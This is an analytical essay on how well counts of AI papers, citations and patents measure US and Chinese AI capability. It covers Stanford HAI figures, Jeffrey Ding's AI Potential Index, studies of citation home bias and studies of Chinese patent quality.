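# Paper and patent counts as measures of US and Chinese AI capability

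## What the counts show and what Ding warns against

A bibliometric count is a total of papers, citations or patents credited to a country. Such totals are cheap to compile and reach back decades, so they turn up in most comparisons of national strength in science. In artificial intelligence they favour China. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the yearly statistical survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, China leads the United States in AI publications, in citations and in granted AI patents. The United States leads in the models themselves: its organisations released 50 notable models in 2025 and China's released 30. (A notable model is one that the research group Epoch AI lists for its performance, historical importance or citations.)

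Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has warned for years that paper and patent totals make China look stronger in AI than it is. People disagree about how well these totals measure what a country can build.

| Measure | Year | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI publications | 2024 | 17.8% | 7.3% |
| Share of citations to AI publications | 2024 | 20.6% | 12.6% |
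| Papers among the year's 100 most cited | 2024 | 41 | 46 |
| Share of AI patents granted | 2024 | 74.2% | 12.1% |
| Notable AI models | 2025 | 30 | 50 |

### What each count contains

Stanford HAI looks for AI papers among the computer science works in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of more than 260 million publications. A program matches their titles and abstracts to a list of 2,369 AI topics. For 2024 this gives about 258,000 journal articles, conference papers, preprints, books and dissertations. A paper that founds a subfield counts the same as a routine application of image recognition to crop photographs. Each paper counts in full for every country where an author's institution is based, so a joint paper from Beijing and Boston counts once for China and once for the United States.

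The survey covers only English-language work. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) adds the Chinese database CNKI to its own collection of papers, and including Chinese-language work can only raise China's figure.

The database lists no country for 39.3% of the 2024 publications, which is almost four times the gap between China's share and the US share. If those papers split the way the rest do, China's share would be about 29% and the US share about 12%, and the ranking would not change, but that split is an assumption. Stanford HAI attributes the sudden growth of this "unknown" group to changes in the database's coverage. The US share of publications also fell by three points that year, and some of the fall may come from the missing country data.

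A country's citation share is the fraction of all citations that go to its papers. It measures how much attention those papers get, including from researchers in the same country. These domestic citations raise the share more in a country with many researchers.

Patent counts need more care because they can measure either applications or grants. An application is a request to a patent office for exclusive rights over an invention. A grant gives those rights, and for a Chinese invention patent or a US utility patent it comes only after a full examination. Many applications never lead to a grant, so a figure for applications can't stand in for a figure for grants. Loose wording can hide the difference. For example, Lynch (2026), in *Inside the AI Index*, Stanford's own summary of the survey, writes that China leads in "patent output", while the underlying chapter counts grants.

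That chapter lists 131,121 AI patents granted worldwide in 2024, about 98,000 of them in China and about 15,900 in the United States. (The text gives the US figure as 15,290 and the chart gives 15,920, but only the chart's number fits the 12.1% share.) Stanford HAI credits each invention to the patent office that first granted it, wherever the inventor lives, so an American company's invention counts toward China's total if the Chinese office grants the first patent.

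The totals also depend heavily on what counts as AI. Stanford HAI identifies AI patents using keywords and the technical codes that patent offices assign. *China Leads the World in AI Patents*, a study from Stanford's Center on China's Economy and Institutions (SCCEI), uses a different classifier and counts 183,302 AI patents granted in China in 2023 and 48,197 in the United States. Its Chinese total alone is larger than Stanford HAI's total for the whole world a year later. China leads on either definition, by about six to one in the Stanford HAI data and by less than four to one in the SCCEI data.

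### From a count to a national advantage

People who cite these totals usually want to say something about power. Getting there from a count takes three steps, which seldom appear in writing:

- A country that produces more papers and patents also produces more good ones.
- A country with more good research can build leading AI.
- A country that can build leading AI gains an economic or military advantage from it.

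Inferring quality from volume is reasonable if the spread of quality is about the same in both countries, which is not quite the case. In 2024 China had 2.4 times the American share of publications but slightly fewer of the 100 most-cited papers. The American lead in the top 100 is shrinking fast, though. Stanford HAI counted 64 American and 33 Chinese papers for 2021, and 46 and 41 for 2024. (Joint papers also count for both countries here, and the 2024 list may still shift as citations come in.) On this quality-adjusted measure, meaning a count weighted by some sign of worth, China's volume has been a poor guide to which country was ahead in any given year but a better guide to the trend.

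In an interview with Fortune (2019), Ding objected that reports of China's lead in AI papers and patents leave out who cites that work. He said researchers outside China cite American papers and patents more often than Chinese ones, which suggests that the Chinese work may be of lower quality.

Good research is also weak evidence of leading models, because the two mostly come from different institutions. Universities and other academic institutions produced 68.1% of AI publications in 2024. Companies produced 87 of the notable models of 2025, and academia produced one. Industry accounted for 17 of the 100 most-cited papers of 2021, 19 of those of 2022 and only six of those of 2024, while its share of notable models kept growing. Developers released 80 of 95 notable models in 2025 without their training code. A laboratory that keeps its methods secret adds nothing to its country's paper count,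 however good its models are. A national paper total for 2024 therefore largely measures university research, and is unlikely to track closely what OpenAI or Alibaba can do.

The papers are still relevant to the models, because universities train the people whom the companies hire, and published methods are open to everyone. But a published Chinese idea is as available to an American company as to a Chinese one.

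Even the best models give a country little advantage if its firms don't use them. In later work, Ding describes this problem in China as a "diffusion deficit".

### Ding's index of AI potential

Ding studies emerging technologies and international relations, and much of his public work is translating what Chinese scholars and bloggers write about AI, as he explains in *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, an interview with the magazine *Asterisk*. The University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published his first long work on the subject, *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018), eight months after China's State Council released a national plan to lead the world in AI. In that work, Ding challenged several beliefs about the plan, including that China was winning an AI arms race.

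Ding was less dismissive of the counts than his later reputation suggests. He wrote that China passed the United States in the volume of AI research in 2014, as measured by patent registrations and articles on deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI. "This is not a case of volume devoid of quality," he wrote. He cited the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which selects the work presented there. Researchers at Chinese institutions gave 42 presentations in 2010, 12.1% of the total, and 138 in 2015, or 20.5%. The American share fell over the same years from 55.2% to 48.4%, which was still more than twice China's.

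Ding found China's fundamental AI research lacking. He cited a McKinsey comparison in which China trailed the United States and Britain by h-index, the largest number n such that n papers have at least n citations each. Ding wrote that Chinese academics and companies tended to apply existing AI techniques.

This fits with what he told Fortune a year later, though his emphasis had changed. A country can give a fifth of the talks at a selective conference even if its average paper draws few foreign readers, because the conference figure covers only the top papers, while the citation figure covers all of them.

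Ding combined four drivers of AI development into what he called the AI Potential Index. For each driver, he averaged one or more measures of a country's share of the world total.

| Driver | What Ding measured (share of world total) | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor production; financing for makers of FPGAs, a type of reprogrammable chip | 5.8 | 46.2 |
| Data | Mobile phone users | 20 | 5.5 |
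| Research and algorithms | AI experts; AAAI presentations | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Commercial AI sector | AI companies; investment in them; start-up funding | 25.9 | 41.1 |

The index is the plain average of the four scores:

China: (5.8 + 20 + 16.8 + 25.9) / 4 = 17

United States: (46.2 + 5.5 + 37.3 + 41.1) / 4 = 33

Hence the report's much-repeated finding that China's AI capabilities were about half of America's.

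The table includes neither paper totals nor patent totals. The volume lead that Ding dated to 2014 does not affect the result, because the research score is based on a headcount of experts and on one selective conference. If Ding had been wrong about research and the two countries' research scores were swapped, giving China 37.3 and the United States 16.8, China's overall score would rise to about 22 and that of the United States would fall to about 27. China would still be behind, mainly because the gap in hardware is 40 points, twice the gap in research.

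China led only on data, which some people in the industry thought was the driver that mattered. Ding used the index to test this idea. If data has a weight of w and each other driver has a weight of 1, China's total is 20w + 48.5 and the American total is 5.5w + 124.6. The totals are equal when w is about 5.2. Ding reported that data would have to matter "over four times" as much as each other driver, which is correct but loose. He multiplied the data score by 2.29 and divided the others by 2.29, so the ratio between the two weights is 2.29 squared, or about 5.2.

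The index puts China ahead if its research scores are replaced with the sort of count that Ding distrusts. With the 2024 shares of granted AI patents, 74.2% for China and 12.1% for the United States, and everything else unchanged, China scores about 31 and the United States about 26. These scores mix data from different decades and shouldn't be read as estimates. But the United States still leads when the two countries' research scores are swapped, and not when raw patent shares replace them, so the result depends a good deal on the choice of research measure.

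Ding openly called the index a first cut. He weighted the drivers equally because there was no agreement on a better weighting, and used the number of mobile phone users as a proxy for data because he couldn't find comparable data figures. Averaging the drivers makes the strong assumption that a surplus of phone users can make up for a shortage of chips. The FPGA measure also leaves out graphics processors, the chips that mattered most for training, even though Ding describes China as particularly dependent on foreign companies for them.

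Ding has remained interested in what patents contain rather than how many there are. In *New-type AI Storage Research Report (Part 2)*, an issue of his weekly newsletter ChinAI, he pointed readers to a study that used a language model to extract information from the text of all invention patent applications at China's patent office. The findings he shared included a sharp decline in the role of overseas knowledge. If that holds for AI, it fits poorly with the 2018 picture of Chinese researchers mostly applying ideas from elsewhere.

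### Checking against the models

By 2023 there were enough large language models (the systems behind chatbots) to assess capability directly. Ding did so with the AI policy researcher Helen Toner and the investor Jenny Xiao in "The Illusion of China's AI Prowess", an essay in *Foreign Affairs*. In *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy*, a December 2024 interview on the podcast The New Bazaar, Ding said they had examined 26 models from Chinese labs, found them "pretty far behind" American ones, and concluded that China was a "fast follower" in AI and was not about to overtake the United States.

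They gave three reasons: high-quality text was scarcer in Chinese than in English, American export controls limited access to advanced chips, and censorship rules made it risky to release a model whose output nobody can fully predict. By the time of the interview, Ding thought the text shortage had eased because Chinese labs were also training on English. None of the three depends on how many papers or patents a country produces, so if they were the real constraints, China could have doubled its totals without bringing its models any closer to American ones.

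A month after the interview, on January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. Stanford HAI compares the two countries' best models using scores from Arena, a public website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. In February 2025, R1 scored 1,400 and the top American model, OpenAI's o1, scored 1,405. In March 2026, the top Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, scored 1,464 and the top American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 1,503.

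This is the source of the much-quoted 2.7% gap, which is 39 points as a percentage of the lower score. The percentage doesn't mean much, because the scale, borrowed from chess ratings, has no natural zero. The difference in points is more informative, because the standard chess formula converts it into an expected win rate. A 39-point lead means that voters should prefer the American model in about 56% of direct comparisons, and a five-point lead means 51%.

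Lynch concludes that China has "nearly erased any U.S. lead". That is fair for what Arena measures, as of March 2026, but it is less clear that Arena measures the right thing. Stanford HAI cites research suggesting that developers can tune models to do well on the site without making them more capable in general. Votes on chat answers also may not separate two models that differ a lot on long, difficult work. Labs have released newer models since March.

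The United States has a wider lead in notable models, but this count is less reliable than it looks. Epoch AI's staff choose the models by hand, and Stanford HAI warns that the list is not a complete count. Citations are one of the grounds for inclusion, so using the list to test whether citations predict good models is partly circular. A single company can also change the comparison. OpenAI contributed 19 models in 2025, and without them the United States has about 31 to China's 30, yet few people would conclude that the two countries would be level without OpenAI.

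Weakness in chips lowered China's score in Ding's 2018 index more than anything else did, and American models still appear to use the most computing power in training, although labs have disclosed too little in recent years for a firm comparison. Yet the best Chinese model was winning about 44 of every 100 votes against the best American one on Arena. Either chips mattered less than the index's equal weighting implied, or Chinese labs found ways to do more with fewer chips, or Arena is too imprecise to detect the difference.

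None of this refutes the fast-follower claim, which is about who reaches a capability first, because a table of scores on one date doesn't record that. OpenAI previewed o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers, in September 2024. DeepSeek's counterpart, R1, arrived four months later and came within five points of it. DeepSeek was following, but only by months, and a reader who took China's score of 17 against America's 33 at face value could easily have expected a lag of years.

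## Papers and citations

Analysts who want to measure more than the number of papers usually count citations, the references that later papers make to earlier ones. A researcher who cites a paper has presumably found some use for it, so citations help distinguish a paper that founds a subfield from one that nobody reads.

Comparing countries by citations is harder, because researchers everywhere favour work from their own country. Ding made this point informally in a complaint to Fortune about who cites Chinese work. *Paper tiger?* (Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay, 2025) measures this bias in the physical sciences, engineering and biomedicine.

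### Measuring home bias

One study covered 3.75 million articles published in 461 top journals between 2000 and 2021, and the 202 million citations they received. Chinese articles drew 57.2% of their citations from China, and American articles drew 37.1% of theirs from the United States.

A large country will have a high home share even if its researchers have no preference at all, because so many of the world's potential citers live there. If nationality played no part, a country with 15% of the world's publications would supply about 15% of the citations to everyone's papers, including its own. Home bias is the excess over that benchmark:

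home bias = (citations from home / all citations received) − (country's publications / world publications)

China: 57.2% − 14.9% = 42.3 points

United States: 37.1% − 21.2% = 15.9 points

Iran and India come next after China, at 23.2 points each. China has the largest home bias in 18 of the 20 fields, including computer science.

To correct a country's total, Qiu and colleagues keep every foreign citation and scale the home citations down to the benchmark. About 9.7 million of China's 16.9 million citations came from home. The benchmark predicts 14.9% of 16.9 million, or 2.5 million, so the correction keeps roughly one home citation in four. Adding the 7.2 million foreign citations gives about 9.8 million. There is a shorter route to the same answer:

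China: 16.9 million × (1 − 0.423) = about 9.8 million

United States: 81 million × (1 − 0.159) = about 68 million

China drops from second place to fourth, behind the United States, Britain and Germany. Its citations per paper fall from 39.7 to 23.0, which takes it from 14th place to 20th.

The United States ranks ahead of China in citations with or without the correction. American papers had almost five times as many citations as Chinese ones before it and seven times as many after it. The correction only changes China's position relative to Britain and Germany, which had 13.8 million and 12.2 million citations before their own corrections.

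The raw totals also favour older papers. A paper from 2003 had 18 years to collect citations, and one from 2019 had two. China's share of the top-journal articles rose from 1.1% to 25.8% over the period, so its papers are much younger on average. This alone would lower its citations per paper, and the home-bias correction doesn't adjust for age.

### Are the extra home citations worth less?

The correction treats about three quarters of China's home citations as noise. That is reasonable if those citations reflect favours or pressure, but not if Chinese researchers are citing good work that they know better than foreigners do.

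Qiu and colleagues do not settle on a cause, but they suspect deference to powerful figures in Chinese academia. They also note that China has no unusual home bias in its trade in goods and services, which suggests that the cause is particular to research. The blog Noahpinion, in *Is the West falling behind in science?*, suggests that the language barrier may keep foreigners from realising how good Chinese science is. Some home citation also has an innocent explanation. A palaeontologist told ThePrint, for *China's rise in research papers has an unfair 'home bias'*, that anyone who writes about the fossils of one region ends up citing the same local authors.

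Qiu and colleagues report one direct test in an appendix. They took 955,029 citations to papers by 751 leading chemists outside the United States. They then used an algorithm from PubMed, the medical literature database, to assess from titles, abstracts and keywords whether the citing and cited papers were on the same topic. In the article, they describe the result as showing that, for home-biased countries, home citations are less likely than foreign ones to be on topic.

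The estimates themselves are milder. In a country with no home bias, a home citation is 8.4 percentage points more likely than a foreign one to be on topic. That advantage shrinks as home bias grows, and China's home bias in this sample is 0.376:

8.4 − (12.1 × 0.376) = about 3.9 points

A Chinese home citation is, if anything, slightly more likely to be on topic than a foreign one, though in a separate estimate for China the difference is not distinguishable from zero. These results are consistent with some padding, but they make it hard to justify discarding three out of every four home citations.

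The correction also treats foreign citations as an unbiased measure of quality. *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) models citations among 39 million papers from 95 countries, allowing for distance and for how much each city publishes. Other countries cite Chinese work less than the model predicts and American work more. Chinese papers are also far more likely to cite American papers than American papers are to cite Chinese ones. Some of this may reflect real differences in quality, but if foreign researchers overlook good Chinese papers, a measure that relies on foreign citations will understate China's total.

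### A rebuttal, and the trouble with both measures

*China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact* (Deng, Ma and Liu, 2026) reaches almost the opposite conclusion, that China's home bias is modest and has been falling for about 15 years. Deng, Ma and Liu work at Chinese public institutions, and a project for China's 15th five-year plan supported the research, so the method deserves a close look.

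One study of about 45 million papers from 1980 to 2025 also found that China's home share of citations is above 50% and rising. To estimate the home share expected by chance, the researchers randomly shuffled the citation links between papers ten times, keeping the publication years on both ends of each link, the length of each paper's reference list and the number of citations each paper receives. They then divided the actual share by the expected share. China's ratio stays above 1, so some home bias remains, but it is falling and is low compared with the ratios for the other four countries studied, the United States, Britain, Germany and India.

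Matching the years is an improvement because most Chinese papers are recent and were cited when China was already large, while the headline figure of 42.3 points is based on China's average size over 22 years. Qiu and colleagues themselves estimated China's bias at about 30 points in a regression with separate benchmarks for each field and for four periods. With that estimate, China would keep about 11.8 million citations, close enough to Germany's uncorrected 12.2 million to put fourth place in doubt.

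Dividing instead of subtracting is a more doubtful change. The figures in *Paper tiger?* allow both calculations:

| Country | Home share of citations | Implied share of world publications | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 57.2% | 14.9% | 42.3 | 3.8 |
| United States | 37.1% | 21.2% | 15.9 | 1.8 |
| India | 26.8% | 3.6% | 23.2 | 7.4 |
| Iran | 24.8% | 1.6% | 23.2 | about 15 |

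China stands out on the difference, while Iran and India stand out on the ratio. A country's size affects both measures, in opposite directions. A small country is unlikely to have a large difference, because even a strong preference for home work gives it a modest home share. (Noahpinion noted this pattern in the ranking, where small European countries are at the bottom.) Size also limits how high the ratio can go, so a country with 25% of the world's papers cannot have a ratio above 4. China's ratio would therefore tend to fall as its share of the world's papers grew, even if its researchers' preferences didn't change.

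This explains much of why one study finds a growing bias and the other a shrinking one, but it doesn't fully explain the claim by Deng and colleagues that China is no worse than other major producers. China is above the United States on both measures in the table, so that claim must rest partly on the year matching or on their wider set of journals. It still looks likely that China has a stronger home preference than the United States, but unlikely that this preference is growing.

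### From science in general to AI

*Paper tiger?* covers little AI research. Computer science accounts for 14 of its 461 journals and about 59,000 (1.6%) of its articles. Its sample of top articles leaves out conference proceedings, although AI researchers present much of their most influential work at conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML.

A study of journals misses the conferences that AI researchers compete hardest to enter, but it covers the most common type of AI publication. Stanford HAI counts about 124,000 AI journal articles and 62,000 conference papers for 2024, and the conference share of AI publications has fallen from 36.6% in 2013 to 23.8%. (The survey's text puts the journal share at 62.8%, but the numbers in its chart work out to 47%.)

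The dates matter more, because the study stops in 2021 and its totals pool years in which China published very little. In computer science, China's share of top-journal articles rose from 2.4% in 2000 to 42.5% in 2021, and averaged just under 20% over the whole period. The 42.5% share is also good evidence of quality in its own right, because editors and referees accepted those articles before anyone could cite them. It isn't wholly independent of citations, since Qiu and colleagues chose the journals by citation-based scores.

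The 100 most-cited AI papers of each year are more recent and include conference work:

| Papers in the top 100 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 33 | 34 | 34 | 41 |
| United States | 64 | 58 | 50 | 46 |
| Sum for the ten places listed | 144 | 128 | 119 | 155 |

The last row adds up the credits of all ten countries and territories in Stanford HAI's chart. The sum exceeds 100 because joint papers are counted more than once. China's count was flat for three years, then rose by seven in 2024. The sum jumped by 30% that year, so a rise in joint papers probably accounts for part of China's gain. The American decline is steadier, and it continued in 2024 despite the extra credits. The survey lists Hong Kong separately, with 15 papers in 2024. If six of those had no mainland author, China and Hong Kong together would be ahead of the United States.

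Citations from within a country can also lift its papers into this list. Deng and colleagues cite a Japanese government study of science in general, which found that 62% of citations to China's top 10% most-cited papers came from within China, compared with 24% for the United States.

Estimates of China's share of citations to AI papers vary by source. In the Stanford HAI data, China receives 20.6% of citations, a smaller lead than its share of papers would suggest. The figures imply that the average American AI paper gets about one and a half times as many citations as the average Chinese one. If home bias in AI matched the figures in *Paper tiger?*, correcting for it would leave China and the United States almost level, at 11.9% and 10.6%. According to Digital Watch's *Report shows China outpacing the US and EU in AI research*, a report from the research technology company Digital Science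 uses a different database and puts China's share of citations at over 40%.

*Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) finds that China leads per paper too. Hung used figures from the OECD's AI observatory, which divide credit for joint papers between countries. Among the 11 countries and the European Union that he compared, China had about 48% of high-impact AI papers in 2025 and 38% of all AI papers. Chinese papers averaged about 38 citations and American ones about 15. Hung did not remove home citations, but applying the corrections from *Paper tiger?* changes the averages to about 22 and 13, which still leaves China ahead.

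An average of 38 citations is suspiciously high, though, for papers that were at most about a year old. The OECD and Stanford HAI start from the same catalogue, OpenAlex, but they define AI and divide credit differently, and each lacks an institution or country for a large part of the papers. Because their results conflict, citations per paper can't yet show whose average AI paper is better. The evidence for Chinese strength at the top is firmer, because the top 100 and the top-journal shares both support it.

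*Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) comes closest to testing citation preferences within AI. It uses about two million AI papers and the later work that cites them, and compares the citations between countries with a random network in which each country keeps its overall volume of citations. The United States and China cite each other less than expected, and the shortfall grew from 2000 to 2021. Researchers in the two countries also write fewer joint papers than expected. *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025), the announcement of the Digital Science report, names China as the strongest collaborator of American AI researchers. The two findings are compatible because two countries this large can share many papers and still share fewer than their size predicts. Since the citation shortfall has grown, a lack of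 American citations is weaker evidence against the quality of a Chinese AI paper than it was in 2000.

Papers with foreign co-authors raise China's overall share of highly cited work. In CSET's *Studying Tech Competition through Research Output*, which covers all fields from 2010 to 2022, 33% of these papers were highly cited, compared with 10% of China's other papers. "Highly cited" here means the top tenth, so China's purely domestic research was roughly average by world standards. Strong researchers may be more likely to find foreign partners, so the gap doesn't show that the partners did the better work.

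Citation counts also don't distinguish between topics. CSET's older report, *Comparing U.S. and Chinese Contributions to High-Impact AI Research*, found that China's highly cited papers leaned towards computer vision, surveillance and industrial uses, while American ones leaned towards new deep learning methods, including transformers, the design behind today's language models. Two countries could therefore have the same number of highly cited papers but differ greatly in how prepared they are to build a chatbot.

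### Research that companies keep to themselves

Companies that keep their methods secret are missing from citation counts as well as paper totals. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now withhold the training code, size, amount of data and training time of several of their most resource-intensive models.

This secrecy probably lowers American paper and citation counts more than Chinese ones, because companies contribute about a quarter of American AI papers and 18% of Chinese ones. Hung also cites a finding by Jurowetzki and others that highly cited AI researchers are especially likely to leave universities for companies, and that their published work becomes less novel and less influential after the move. He considers this a plausible but untested explanation for the fall in Western citations.

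The top 100 gives a rough idea of how large the effect could be. Between 2022 and 2024, the number of papers from industry fell by 13, and the number with an American author fell by 12. The two declines may not involve the same papers, since Chinese companies such as Tencent and Baidu also appear in the list. The list always has 100 places, so when Google keeps secret a result that would have made the list, a paper from elsewhere takes its place. Some of China's gain since 2022 may have come about this way, without any change in the quality of Chinese research.

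## Patents

Patents cover some of the company research that papers miss. To patent an invention, a company has to publish how it works, so patent records include inventions from firms that don't present their research at conferences. Neither count includes training methods that a laboratory keeps secret.

### What goes into a Chinese total

China's patent office issues three kinds of patent. *The Anatomy of Chinese Innovation* (Boeing, Brandt and colleagues, 2024) reports that in an average year 40% of applications are for invention patents, 40% for utility models and 20% for designs, so a total that includes all three is two and a half times the invention total. Utility models cover smaller improvements, and the office grants them without a full examination. A US "utility patent" corresponds to a Chinese invention patent, not to a utility model. The main studies below count only invention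 patents, so utility models can't explain the Chinese lead in those studies.

In China, an application for an invention patent is examined only if the applicant requests the examination and pays for it separately. *Creating the China Patent Dataset* (Lerner, Narain and colleagues, 2024) lists the fees as 900 yuan to file and 2,500 yuan for the examination. An applicant who only needs to report a filing therefore pays about a quarter of the full price, and the patent office still publishes the application after 18 months.

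Some applicants had good reason to stop after applying, because many local government and company quota schemes appear to have rewarded applications rather than grants. In the first version of their study, Boeing and colleagues also list national patent targets, subsidies and tax cuts among the policies that distorted patenting. They add that heavy workloads and low pay may have made examiners less careful, in which case they granted some weak applications.

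Paying firms for each patent has effects beyond producing junk patents. *Haste Makes Waste* fits an economic model to data on Chinese industrial firms from 2011 to 2013 and separates three effects of such subsidies on growth. Firms innovate more, which raises growth. But they also shift towards small improvements, which need fewer skilled researchers than radical inventions, and the growing number of small improvements lowers the value of each one.

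In January 2021, China's patent office told local governments to stop subsidising applications by the end of June and to phase out payments for granted patents by 2025. Most patents in the studies below predate those deadlines.

Duplicates can also inflate counts of Chinese patents, because China's patent office can publish one invention several times under different numbers. For *Sputnik Moments*, a 2025 presentation, Lerner and colleagues linked 24 million Chinese patent numbers to 16.3 million distinct patents.

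Each office's patent total also includes inventions from overseas, and the overseas share is now much larger in the US than in China. Overseas applicants filed more than half of China's invention applications in most years before the mid-2000s, but only about 10% by the late 2010s. Boeing and colleagues found that the overseas share of patents granted by the US office rose from about 45% to 55% over the same period.

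### Which patents count as AI

Neither country's patent office has an official category for AI. Researchers at the US office built a program to find AI patents, and many studies depend on it. Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Patents in the United States and China* that 40.5% of the patents flagged by the original 2022 version were about AI (its precision), and that it flagged 37.5% of all AI patents (its recall).

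Suppose the program finds 375 of 1,000 real AI patents, and those 375 are 40.5% of everything it flags. It then flags 375 / 0.405 = 926 patents, of which about 550 are not AI patents. The total is close to 1,000 only because the 625 missed patents and the 550 false alarms nearly cancel out. A study that used the flagged patents to examine who owns AI patents, or how good they are, would mostly be describing other technology.

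The program's 87% accuracy hid this problem because about 80% of the test patents were not about AI, so a program that labeled every patent "not AI" would have been about 80% accurate. The US office has since updated its program, and Fang and colleagues had no test results for the new version.

Researchers trained a language model on the patent office's hand-labelled examples and reached 97% precision and 91% recall. In a collection containing 1,000 AI patents, the model would find 913 and wrongly flag about 28 patents that aren't about AI. These rates come from American patents. For Chinese patents, the researchers checked that flagged patents shared vocabulary and citations with American AI patents, which is reassuring but doesn't give an error rate.

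| Grants in 2023 | China | United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI patents | 183,302 | 48,197 | 3.8 |
| All patents | 895,488 | 227,499 | 3.9 |
| AI share of all patents | 20.5% | 21.2% | |

China's lead in AI patents is almost exactly as large as its lead in patents overall. By this measure, Chinese inventors don't favour AI any more than inventors patenting at the US office do, and whatever raised Chinese patenting in general is enough to explain the AI lead. The lead is also recent, since the two offices granted almost the same number of AI patents over the whole period from 2010 to 2023, about 652,000 in China and 660,000 in the United States.

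The model labels one in five patents as AI, which seems high. It counts a patent if it flags it for any of seven subfields, so false positives from all seven add up. If each false positive fell on a different patent, the published test results imply that about 5% of non-AI patents would be counted by mistake. These could make up a fifth of each country's AI patent count, though this estimate is rough because the test sets are small. The ratio between the two countries' counts is more reliable than either count, provided that the model makes similar mistakes on US and Chinese patents.

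The US count includes many patents owned by foreign companies. Canon, Samsung, Sony, Fujitsu and Toshiba are among the ten largest owners of AI patents in the United States, while the ten largest owners in China are all Chinese. If foreign inventors' share of AI patents in each country in 2023 matched their share of all patents, Chinese inventors would have received about 165,000 AI patents at home and American inventors about 22,000, a ratio of more than seven to one. Comparing the two patent offices' totals therefore probably understates China's lead in the number of patents.

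### Are Chinese AI patents worthless?

Fang and colleagues used share prices to test whether companies filed AI patents only to collect subsidies, in which case investors should have no reason to care about them. They estimated each patent's worth from how far the company's share price moved, beyond the wider market's movement, around the day the patent was granted. AI patents were worth more than other patents in both countries, in all seven subfields. In China the gap was widest in language processing, knowledge processing and computer vision.

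This is good evidence that Chinese AI patents are not worthless, but it shows little else. It compares them only with other Chinese patents, and if many of those only pad the count, AI patents could be worth more and still be poor. The average American patent is worth more than the average Chinese one, which Fang and colleagues attribute to the size of the stock markets and the companies listed on them. Company size could also explain part of the gap between AI patents and other Chinese patents, because large companies own many of the AI patents, and the same percentage rise in share price is worth more money at a large company.

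The test also covers only publicly traded companies. Stanford SCCEI's summary of the research extends the premium to patents held by universities, which have no share price from which to measure it.

For universities and state-owned companies, Fang and colleagues instead calculated how often private companies cite each kind of owner's patents. They adjusted for how many patents each kind holds and scaled the scores to add up to 1.

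| Who cites | Universities and institutes | Private companies | State-owned companies | Score with no preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese private companies | 0.212 | 0.467 | 0.321 | 0.333 |
| US companies | 0.475 | 0.525 | (none listed separately) | 0.5 |

Chinese private companies cite patents from state-owned companies about as often as chance predicts, and they cite a university patent less than half as readily as a private one (0.212 / 0.467 = 0.45). Fang and colleagues add the scores for universities and state-owned companies, get 0.533, and conclude that private companies are more likely to build on state-sector patents than on each other's. This sum is misleading because a company with no preference among the three kinds of owner would give each a score of one third, so the two state-sector scores would add up to 0.667, which is higher than the actual figure.

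American companies are about 90% as likely to cite a university patent as a company patent. Fang and colleagues call American universities an "ivory tower" because their inventors mostly cite other academics, but industry uses American academic patents more than Chinese ones. Chinese companies still cite thousands of university and state-sector patents, so "junk" is too strong a word for them, though the citations don't show that these patents are especially useful.

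### Who depends on whom

Fang and colleagues also measured how much Chinese inventors rely on American patents:

reliance = (citations to US patents / number of US patents) ÷ (citations to Chinese patents / number of Chinese patents)

A score of 1 means inventors cite both countries' patents equally readily. Each country's reliance on the other's patents has risen since about 2005, but unevenly. Chinese AI inventors draw on American patents more than Chinese inventors in other fields do, while American AI inventors draw on Chinese patents less than American inventors in other fields.

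Stanford HAI reports the opposite pattern, with American filings often citing Chinese patents and Chinese filings seldom citing American ones. Both findings can be right because Stanford HAI describes the raw flow of citations, and Chinese patents contain few citations. Boeing and colleagues found that the average Chinese application receives only 0.44 citations. Chinese filings can therefore contain few citations to American patents even if these make up a large share of their citations. The ratio is the better guide to dependence because it adjusts for how much each country's inventors cite and how many patents are available to cite.

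Chinese patents have become less dependent on American science. In *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation*, Chen and Esposito (2026) took scientific phrases from millions of Chinese invention patents and looked for the same phrases in earlier papers, rather than relying on citations. In 2000, 1% of the matches were to papers from China and 32% to papers from the United States. By 2025, the shares were 26% and 17%, and China's share was also the larger of the two in AI.

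Some of this is due to the growth in Chinese papers. If Chinese researchers write more papers on every topic, more matches will be to Chinese papers even if inventors get their ideas from the same places as before. A second test partly avoids this problem by crediting each phrase to the country that published it first. Among phrases less than ten years old, China's share rose from 7% to 46%, and the American share fell from 21% to 12%. Among older phrases, the United States still had 41% and China 3%. Chinese inventors seem to use older ideas that came largely from America and newer ideas that come increasingly from China.

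### Has quality kept up with quantity?

*Chinese Sputnik Moments?* (Lerner, Narain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of whether Chinese patents have kept their quality as their numbers grew rapidly. It collected almost 14 million Chinese patent publications and examined those in technologies that the US Department of Defense considers critical, which include AI. The quality of these patents did not decline relative to American patents on any of four measures based on the patents' text.

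The comparison may even be unfair to China, because the data Lerner and colleagues described in 2024 include Chinese applications that never became patents, while the American data include only granted patents.

China trails the United States in the share of patents that contain "disruptive" technical language. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Forget DeepSeek. China's real 'Sputnik moment' is happening on campus*, reports that this share rose in China from under 2% in the early 1990s to 16% in 2022, compared with roughly 20% in the United States. Other measures are more favourable to China. Ostertag (2026), in *Chinese Patents in Several Critical Technologies Are Closer to the Scientific Frontier*, notes that Chinese patents gained on American ones in textual importance in almost all the critical technologies between 2006 and 2021.

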